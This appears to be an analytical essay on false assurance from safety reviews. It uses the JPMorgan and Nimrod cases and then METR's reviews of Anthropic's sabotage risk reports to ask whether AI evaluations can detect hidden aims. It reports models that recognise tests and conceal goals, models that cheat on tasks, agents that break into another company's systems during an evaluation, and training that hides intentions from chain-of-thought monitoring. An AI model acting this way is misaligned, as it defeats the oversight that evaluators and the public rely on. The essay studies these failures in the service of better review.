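False assurance is a rise in confidence in safety after a review that could not have revealed the danger. Few reviews are completely unable to reveal danger, so it makes sense to treat false assurance as a matter of degree. In the example, it is about seven percentage points, the gap between the 2 per cent the reader believes and the 9 per cent the review supports.

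Those seven points can change a decision. Suppose a company's board will release a system only if the chance of danger is below 5 per cent. Without a review, the board would put the chance at 10 per cent and wait. It would also wait if it understood how weak the review was, but it would release the system if it overrated the reviewer.

A fail from the same reviewer is much more informative than a pass, so even a weak review can give a useful warning. Ten dangerous systems and 18 safe ones fail, so a system that fails has a 36 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 10 per cent before the review.

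### Why the pass rate is unknown

In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants passed nearly nine out of ten particulate readings that were over the limit, even assuming that every excess they reported was real. The 90 per cent pass rate in the example is therefore plausible for a bad system of checks.

The back-checks make this calculation possible because engineers could measure the same chimneys again. The same calculation can't currently be done for catastrophic AI risk, because it would require a collection of AI systems known to be capable of causing a catastrophe and likely to do so, and no such collection exists. A researcher would also have to submit those systems to reviewers who did not know which they were.

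Testing reviewers on reports with planted flaws is the nearest substitute for knowing how often they miss real ones. If they caught all of 20 flawed risk reports, one could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than 14 per cent of reports with flaws of that kind. But the miss rate differs by type of danger. A reviewer might catch nearly every model that gives instructions for making a pathogen and miss almost every model that conceals its aims.

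A reader who treats every pass rate between 20 and 90 per cent as equally likely should put the chance of danger after a pass at about 6 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, but much less so than a favourable headline.

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety engineering researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) observe that regulators typically assume that a check which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. Where that assumption fails, they call the check probatively blind, meaning that it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

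On their account, blindness is a property of a particular check, not of the method it uses. One team might find a real hazard with a standard technique for tracing the causes of a failure, while another fills in the technique's diagram and learns nothing. They also distinguish finding out whether something is safe from demonstrating to others that it is. The two tasks look similar and often share a name, so people can easily do the second while believing they have done the first.

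They define a blind check as one that cannot change the beliefs of the people in charge. To recognise one after an accident, they look for a check that was meant to provide new information but left those beliefs unchanged. That sign alone is too broad, because a good test of a safe aircraft may also leave a confident manager's mind unchanged. Given their definition, it is fairer to ask whether the check could have produced bad news and whether anyone would have acted on it. A check can fail because the reviewer is unable to see the danger, or because the reviewer sees it and writes it down without affecting the decision.

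### JPMorgan's halved risk figure

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office were building credit positions that would lose the bank about $6 billion. The office measured its risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. That year it adopted a new VaR model, which a risk committee had approved.

The bank's own task force later found that the bank had never upgraded its technology to automate the model's calculations, according to the magazine CFO. An internal group that reviewed the model found that staff did the calculations on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone". The project management consultant Henrico Dolfing (2024) quotes the bank's report as saying that staff had to fill in the spreadsheets "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another", and treats this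 as one of several faults in how the bank built the model. A single pasting error or mistyped formula could change the result.

Using the new model, the bank first reported a VaR of $67 million for the office for the first quarter of 2012. After the losses emerged, it went back to the old method and restated the figure as $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports. For the first quarter of 2011, however, both methods gave $60 million. A validator who compared them on that quarter alone would have seen no difference, because they gave different figures only for the positions the traders built later.

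The bank also had a contrary estimate from a different risk model, which indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the investment site Insider Monkey's digest of the investigation into the trades. A risk manager in the office dismissed that figure as "garbage". The OCC, the bank's main regulator, later called the way the bank had introduced the VaR model "shocking".

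A lower figure doesn't prove that a model is wrong, since the old one might have exaggerated the risk. Even a figure of $129 million would not have predicted a loss of billions. VaR gives a threshold for ordinary bad days. It doesn't measure how much worse the worst days could be, or how losses build up over months. The approval therefore cannot explain the whole disaster.

It does explain why the $67 million figure deserved less trust than it appeared to. The committee either accepted a known weakness in the spreadsheets or missed it, depending on whether the internal group reached its view of them before or after the approval. Either way, someone who knew only that the bank had approved the model could not tell that the figure depended on people copying numbers by hand. The approval was also unlikely to meet much resistance, because the task force found, as CFO reports, that the office's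 risk committee met infrequently and some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and met a very hot duct.

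The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A risk report is a similar document. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

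BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team had not read them carefully either, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

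QinetiQ would have signed whatever the reports contained. It would therefore have passed unsafe aircraft as often as safe ones, so by Bayes' rule its signature is no evidence that the Nimrod was safe. On paper, though, three organisations had checked the aircraft. Extra checks reduce the danger only if they can catch what earlier ones missed. If two independent reviewers each pass 20 per cent of unsafe systems, only 4 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent.

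Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it came from when the aircraft was younger and flew less demanding missions. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he pointed to heavier use from the late 1990s and growing maintenance problems. A duct had also ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004, which the inquiry thought people should have taken as a warning.

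He added in the speech that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that very few people at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed. The engineers and crews there might have asked about H73. He said that military safety cases had lulled people into "a sense of false security" and that auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had likewise complained that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

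Yet Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with the crews' help, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The Nimrod's investigators had the right hazard on their list, but somebody still had to read the list. His inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such documents are ceremonial by nature.

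### What inquiries leave out

Hood's objection to Power also applies here, because these cases show how reviewers can pass something faulty but not how often they do. Suppose two countries each have 100 dangerous aircraft designs. Reviewers pass five in the strict country and 90 in the lax one, and engineers correct the rest. When a dangerous design causes a crash, investigators in either country will find that reviewers had passed it. The lax country will have more crashes, but investigators cannot tell from a single crash whether their country's reviewers are strict or lax.

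Nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case reveals a hot duct and engineers move it. Rae and Alexander's research also leaves out such successes. They examined four major accidents, chosen because existing accounts gave beliefs about safety a large part in what happened. They also had to infer people's beliefs from their actions, assuming that everyone acted reasonably. This is a sensible way to describe a phenomenon that nobody has defined well. Finding out how common it is would require re-examining a random sample of favourable reviews, including those of systems that never failed.

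### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot settle

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) discusses tests in which evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Such tests can measure bias, and they can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example when it completes a difficult cyberattack. But they cannot prove that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals its aims during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden aims.

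Seth and Sankarapu, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, think governments increasingly ask for evidence on this kind of question. They examined 21 laws, treaties, guidelines and company frameworks. For each one, they judged how much access to a model the expected evidence assumes and how much independent evaluators can routinely get. Their scale runs from questioning the model, through reading the company's documents, to examining the model's internal workings. When evaluators can routinely get less access than the evidence assumes, they call the difference an "audit gap".

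All seven instruments that they discuss in most detail had such a gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency about the most advanced models, did worst, because they judged that checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that independent evaluators do not yet have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework did best, because many of its claims break down into parts that testers can check from the outside.

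The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also point out that a company may satisfy a law by documenting its own procedures, so a law that mentions a danger may not require proof that the danger is absent. They based their estimate of evaluators' access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before METR's researchers got desks at Anthropic.

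The paper's central argument survives these weaknesses, but it proves less than the title suggests. It shows that unsafe models could pass as often as safe ones, but not that they do. A model with hidden aims might be bad at hiding them. If it revealed them in one test out of 100, and the tests were independent, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200 tests. A pass would then be strong evidence that a model had no hidden aims.

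Looking inside the model might help. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool for detecting a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activity. In a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If a whole review caught even 95 per cent of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, a pass would lower the chance of danger in the earlier example from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

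The researchers knew which responses were deceptive because they had set up the situations themselves, and a probe that works there may miss an aim that nobody planned. A developer might also train a model in a way that gets it past the probe without making it any safer. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest case against their proposal is the risk of replacing one fragile kind of assurance with another. They suggest a voluntary trial that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence. The outside verifier would publish the result even if the developer's findings didn't hold up. If the trial fails, they would rather have governments ask for narrower claims than accept weak evidence for broad ones.

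### When a model knows it is being tested

Concealment gets easier if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose a review passes 20 per cent of unsafe models that don't notice the test and 98 per cent of those that do, because they behave like safe ones. If unsafe models notice half the time, 59 per cent of them pass, and a model that passes has about a 6 per cent chance of being unsafe. If they notice nine times out of ten, about 90 per cent pass, and the strong review is about as informative as the weak one in the original example, though the reviewer has done nothing differently and might not know that anything has changed.

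Models adjust to their audience. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that when the person seemed to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do, so evaluators have lost one way of noticing when a model adjusts to its audience.

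The effects were small on average, and caution around experts is very different from hiding a dangerous aim. A model could also recognise every test and still have nothing to hide. But an evaluator wants to know how a model treats an ordinary user, and these models behaved slightly differently with the evaluator. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, went much further in an open statement, writing that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

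Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is less convinced, because reading a random selection of real conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right. Ordinary use shows how a model behaves when there are no signs of a test, but rare, catastrophic behaviour may not appear in any sample until it is too late.

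Other evaluators are more hopeful about the evidence they already have. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. But he also thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, considers evaluations among the industry's best evidence on safety. A reader who dismissed every favourable result because models might be pretending would discard that evidence. Someone who treats a strong review as a weak one puts the danger at 9 per cent when it is really 2, and may hold back something useful.

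### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, METR reported after investigating. A safeguard that should have kept the agents out of other people's computers did not work, which gave anyone who had relied on OpenAI's controls reason to trust those controls less.

In the JPMorgan and Nimrod cases, investigators could point to the approval and to the specific weakness that got through. To count the Hugging Face break-in as another case of something faulty passing review, a critic would need to find an assurance, published before July, that covered the barriers around that kind of evaluation. A general statement that OpenAI takes security seriously would not be enough, nor would a test of whether a model refuses to help hackers.

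METR's pilot assessment of internal agents at OpenAI and three other companies covered a period before the break-in, so it could be an example of false assurance. It would be one only if METR had vouched for the barriers that failed, or if readers had reasonably thought it had. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring cannot be an example, since it began after the break-in. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer's controls can fail, but the investigation of how the agents got in does not show that an outside reviewer had approved those controls.

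### Weak reviews with honest labels

Someone who favours reviewing AI systems can accept everything in the Bayes example and still defend a weak review. If the reviewer states that nine out of ten unsafe systems would pass, and readers believe it, a pass lowers their estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe only from 10 per cent to 9.3, so it doesn't falsely reassure them. If the system fails the review, everyone learns something important. A review that takes little effort is therefore worth doing, because it sometimes catches a disaster.

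Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. According to SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model, which NPR describes, the two organisations agreed on five business days for the work and SecureBio got four. SecureBio had also narrowed the scope of its assessment. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Some bank validators also have to hurry, but they do not always tell the readers of their reports.

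The limits of a review also have to reach the person who makes the decision. BAE's documents marked H73 as open, and an internal group at JPMorgan called the spreadsheets error prone, but the people who relied on the approvals did not act on these caveats. A risk report passes through even more people. An evaluator may write ten careful pages on what the tests could not detect, an executive may reduce them to a bullet point for the board, and a minister may hear only that "independent experts found the risk to be low".

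Reviewers could state the limits of their tests in the conclusion itself, where readers are less likely to miss them. "We found no sign of hidden aims, but our tests would probably have missed them in a model that recognised it was being tested" is much harder to turn into a reassuring headline than the first half alone. Seth and Sankarapu similarly want lawmakers to specify in legislation how far evidence from behavioural tests can be relied on.

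A weak review can do harm even when everyone understands its limits, if it takes the place of a stronger one. A company has only so many engineers who can answer an evaluator's questions, so a weak review may take up time that a stronger one would need. Any completed review may also satisfy the law, whatever its readers think of it.

Researchers could test whether readers believe a review's stated limits. They could ask board members and officials how likely a system is to be dangerous, give them a favourable review, and ask again. They would also ask how likely the reviewer would have been to catch a dangerous system. If people said the review would have caught hardly any dangerous systems but were still much less worried after reading it, the stated limits would not be preventing undue reassurance.

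## The first reply: adversarial review makes assumptions explicit

Defenders of external review reply that a reviewer who tries to refute an argument makes its author write down the assumptions it depends on. Other people can then check those assumptions, whatever they think of the reviewer's verdict.

### How questions expose a premise

Suppose a software company claims that its AI assistant cannot leak a hospital's patient records without anyone noticing. The reviewer breaks this claim into the subclaims it depends on: a log captures every record the assistant opens, somebody reads the log, and that person would recognise a leak. The reviewer then asks what supports each one. The company produces the log, and the reviewer sees that it has no entries for weekends.

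The company can now supply the missing evidence, perhaps from a backup system that also runs at weekends. It can weaken the claim and promise only that staff would notice a leak on a weekday. If it does neither, the reviewer publishes the objection and readers can see what evidence is missing.

Adversarial review revealed this without anyone having to wait for a leak, so the method works where outcomes analysis does not. A reviewer can find a missing premise, a miscount or an overstated conclusion in a report about catastrophe just as in one about patient records.

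But an explicit premise can still be false. If the weekday log misses half the records and the reviewer accepts the company's description of it, the argument will still look complete. The reviewer may also overlook a danger that the company left out, such as a second assistant. An evaluator can reduce this problem by building its own case about the risk, as METR did when it assessed the AI agents that four developers use internally.

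The method also depends on publication, because a company that can suppress a review can keep the gap hidden. Anthropic had a general right to veto the reviews METR wrote in March and May 2026, which it did not use. METR accepted the veto while the two organisations piloted the process, but wants future publication checks to cover only redactions.

### October 2025: a wrong answer on a checklist

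METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a claim that two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic uses that word for harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

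- it was unreliable at highly complex tasks;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

METR read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 fell below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR also listed assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

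Part of the checklist concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still having them. Anyone who later reads that reasoning for signs of sabotage would be reassured without good reason.

Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the final text, Anthropic (2025) wrote that internal miscommunications had become clear "only in response to questions from METR", and that the work with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. It had moved away from this kind of pressure in training two newer models, Sonnet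 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

This is the defenders' best evidence from METR's three reviews. The company had given a wrong answer about its own training, apparently without realizing it, and discovered the mistake because an outsider asked what the answer was based on.

METR had less success checking the other answers, so it stated its assumptions much more thoroughly than it tested them. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen what the company wrote on the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

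Several objections remained in the published review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hide a dangerous motive only by reasoning about how to do so, which would show up in its chain of thought. METR replied that a model might hide a motive by instinct, especially after training pressure of the kind Anthropic had just discovered. It also wanted Anthropic to specify what it meant by a "complex" task, and how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

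Anthropic also had its own staff attack the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, as the internal reviewers. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by a member of the group behind the report, says this team had all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Like METR, the team agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence.

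Bowman and colleagues largely accepted both reviews, though not every criticism, and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements. They credit the process with substantial revisions to their account of how a model could cause harm, and with the changes to training. The two endorsements may not be independent, though, because METR had read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own.

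### March 2026: a condition that disappeared

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar argument about a more capable model, this time with eight routes and four general claims. METR again saw the full text, including five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft of the internal critique. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February, received comments two weeks later and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and METR published it alongside a second review that covers the revised text. Outsiders can compare the two reviews to see which objections Anthropic dealt with.

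In 2025 Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since a model inside another company might have more chances to sabotage that company's research. The 2026 report omitted this condition but still argued that sabotage at other developers was unlikely. In one of its objections, METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, and it repeated the request in its review of the revised text. A reviewer who had never seen the earlier report might not have noticed the omission.

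METR's main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss serious misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests as artificial, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and different checks for cheating on the two models.

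METR also thought that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied heavily on a staff survey, and reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and that all five had changed their answers after the company contacted them.

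In answer to one of METR's questions, Anthropic said privately that its experiments on secret side tasks, in which a model tries to do something suspicious without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

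Some of the revisions improved the argument. Anthropic had claimed that its current training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, but its argument concentrated on reinforcement learning. METR objected that such goals could also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim.

Both before and after the revision, METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests. But in both reviews it agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

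### May 2026: the missing survey answer

The survey came up again when METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that AI could automate research too quickly for anyone to manage the results. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's staff did not think that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.
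2. Opus 4.6 was therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other research, so a model that cannot automate AI research cannot yet automate dangerous work in other fields either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

The survey mattered so much because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show its limits. METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it a confidential document. The document contained the survey questions, a description of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

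The questionnaire was a poor basis for the first step. On the most important question, the lowest available answer was that replacing a researcher was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A participant who thought the idea absurd would have ticked the same box, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people write in their own number.

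The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity.

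Anthropic had then gone back only to the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Selective follow-up can bias a survey even without any pressure. Some participants will misread a question and give an answer that is too reassuring. If the company checks only the worrying answers, it will correct mistakes that overstated the risk but not those that understated it.

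METR found the miscount when it asked about these conversations. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it now told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that fifteen people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered.

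One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the total, but it came from one of only five people who had raised a concern. METR had itself missed the error two months earlier, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. So a capable reviewer can overlook a simple mistake on the first reading, but a second round of questions can uncover it.

METR also found gaps later in the argument. Even without full automation, AI systems could speed up AI progress enormously if they did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction of the research. Ruling out full automation therefore doesn't rule out the danger. METR thought AI research was probably an early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. METR did not examine this claim deeply because it lacked expertise in biology and cybersecurity.

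On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered the risk report as it then stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result and restore the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used when asking participants to imagine improvements to the surrounding software. The updated version leaves those two problems out of its objections, but METR recommends reading the original.

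METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because it had found limits to Opus 4.6's abilities in its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

### How many objections Anthropic answered

METR grades its objections by how much they matter to the report's main conclusion. A critical objection would probably change that conclusion. A significant one casts real doubt on an intermediate claim, and a minor one is very unlikely to affect the conclusion. The table gives METR's own totals for October 2025 and a count of the objections it listed in the other two reviews.

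| Review | Significant objections, before and after revision | Minor objections, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The October figures are harder to interpret, because some of the objections in the final version were new and METR dropped others after private explanations. In 2026 Anthropic dealt with only three of the 13 significant objections, and one of those was the miscounted answer, which is easy to correct. Some of the others would take months of work to answer, such as METR's complaint that nobody had properly measured how well Opus 4.6 could reason in ways people cannot follow.

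METR did not call any objection in these reviews critical, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the grades depend on whether METR believes the conclusion, and METR can believe it for reasons unrelated to the developer's evidence. In May METR wrote that, without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have called some of the objections critical if the answers had not satisfied it. A reader who looks only for the word "critical" would not know that, by METR's own account, the report's evidence failed to establish its conclusion. METR could avoid this by grading each objection twice, once against the developer's own evidence and once against everything METR knows.

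### The critic's answer

A critic can accept all of this and still call the review a ritual. METR reviewed three arguments and agreed with all three conclusions. In May it agreed even though it judged the evidence inadequate, so a critic can fairly ask what a developer would have to write for METR to disagree. Two of the three verdicts relied on observations made after the model's release, which a company cannot have when it decides whether to release a model. METR published each review when the model was already in use.

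Little also depended on the reviews' findings. Anthropic described its 2025 report as a pilot that its policy did not yet require, so even a damning review would not necessarily have stopped anything. It edited the text after hearing from the reviewers, but the edits mostly clarified the existing situation and added no safeguards. On this view, METR gives the developer free help with its writing. Anthropic receives a list of weak points, repairs the easy ones and publishes a more persuasive argument about the same model. If readers then feel safer, the review has increased false assurance.

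Developers can also concede an objection without changing their conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does this several times with versions of his objections.

The critic can also point to training pressure on the chain of thought. In 2025, Anthropic said it had moved away from such pressure but did not promise a strict ban. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an Alignment Forum post, describes how the company went on applying it by mistake. The post adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning for the claims in its risk report, and so did not treat protecting that ability as a top priority. A developer can thus avoid a reviewer's question about a premise by dropping the premise, which makes the argument tidier but leaves people no better able to tell what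 the model is thinking.

### Could the conclusions simply be true?

METR may have agreed three times because Anthropic was right three times. Suppose each conclusion had a 95 per cent chance of being true. A perfect reviewer would then have agreed with all three about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), while a reviewer who approves everything would always have done so. Someone who began by thinking METR equally likely to be either kind of reviewer should now put the chance that it approves everything at only 54 per cent.

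The result depends heavily on how dangerous one already thought the models were. A critic who gave each conclusion a 50 per cent chance of being right would expect a perfect reviewer to agree with all three one time in eight, and should now be 89 per cent confident that the reviewer approves everything. Defenders and critics can therefore reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same three verdicts, because they disagree more about the models than about METR.

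The objection to using evidence from after release is stronger for March than for May. In March the concern was that Opus 4.6 might have hidden goals, and a few weeks without incident are weak evidence about a model that could be waiting for a better opportunity. In May the question was what the model could do. Many researchers had access to it and good reason to use it, so if it could have automated a scientific field, somebody would probably have noticed. Even so, Anthropic could not use that evidence to decide whether its next model was safe to release.

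Defenders of adversarial review can argue that a written argument helps reviewers assess the next model. Now that METR has explained what was wrong with the survey, it can check whether the next one has a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities. METR caught the missing condition about other developers by comparing the new argument with the old one. A company that keeps its reasoning vague can drop a premise without having to explain why.

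Anthropic's sabotage reports assume that its alignment audits would detect a model that was trying to undermine the company. Anthropic later tested this assumption by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and investigating whether the audits would detect them. METR had complained in 2025 that earlier trials of this sort used misbehaviour that was too easy to find. The new models acted openly, so the test cannot show whether the audits would detect subtle sabotage.

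In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is evidence that the verdict is not fixed in advance. The change supports external review only if METR's objections contributed to it, since Anthropic could have reached the new estimate by studying its newer models.

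### A record of changed decisions

A company could settle much of this dispute by keeping a record of its decisions. Before a review began, it would file a plan with the reviewer stating when it intended to release the model, who would have access, which safeguards it would use and how much of the model's activity it would monitor. Afterwards it would add each objection, its own reply and any change to the plan, with the date and the reason.

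Without a record of what Anthropic originally planned, nobody can tell which changes the review caused. Anthropic wrote that METR helped to "accelerate" changes in how it trained its models, which suggests that some of them might have happened anyway. If the company had recorded in August 2025 that it meant to make them the following spring, METR could claim credit for bringing them forward by several months, but it could claim much more if there had been no such plan on record.

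The record would also separate corrections to a report, such as the new survey count, from changes to safeguards. In March METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of its use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent. If Anthropic did this because of the review, it would have a better chance of catching sabotage, whatever it concluded in its next report.

If review is a ritual, a dozen such records would contain many corrected sentences and hardly any altered plans, even where the reviewer had made significant objections. If review works, significant objections should alter plans more often than minor ones. A significant objection that the reviewer had to repeat for one model after another would support the critic's view.

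METR has already raised the same problem more than once. In October 2025 it advised Anthropic to develop better ways of establishing the limits of more capable models. In March 2026 it objected that the main evidence of those limits was a survey of 16 employees, and in May it found that the same survey could not support the conclusion. Tests that establish these limits are difficult to design, and Opus 4.6 was already too capable for most of the ones Anthropic had. But METR wrote in March that building better ones was still feasible.

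## The second reply: review makes weak arguments expensive

A developer may keep using a staff survey to show the limits of its models because a survey takes days, while a better test takes months to design. The second reply to the ritual critique is that external review can give the developer a reason to write a stronger argument before the review, if it expects a capable critic to expose a weak one and expects to suffer for it. Much of the benefit would then not appear in published reviews, because the worst arguments would never reach a reviewer.

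### When a weak argument pays

An invented example shows what this reply depends on. A strong argument that a model is safe costs the developer 10 units of money and staff time, because somebody has to run new experiments. A weak one costs 2. If the reviewer exposes the weak argument, the developer suffers some loss, such as bad publicity or a delayed release. The developer prefers the weak argument whenever

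cost of weak argument + (chance of detection × loss if detected) < cost of strong argument

The weak argument saves the developer 8 units, so the expected penalty has to exceed 8 to change the developer's choice. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty itself must exceed 16.

| Chance that the reviewer detects a weak argument | Loss needed to change the developer's choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 80 |
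| 25% | more than 32 |
| 50% | more than 16 |
| 80% | more than 10 |
| 100% | more than 8 |

If the loss is zero, the developer prefers the weak argument even when the reviewer detects every flaw. This is the ritual case, in which the reviewer can be skilled, honest and right without affecting what anybody does.

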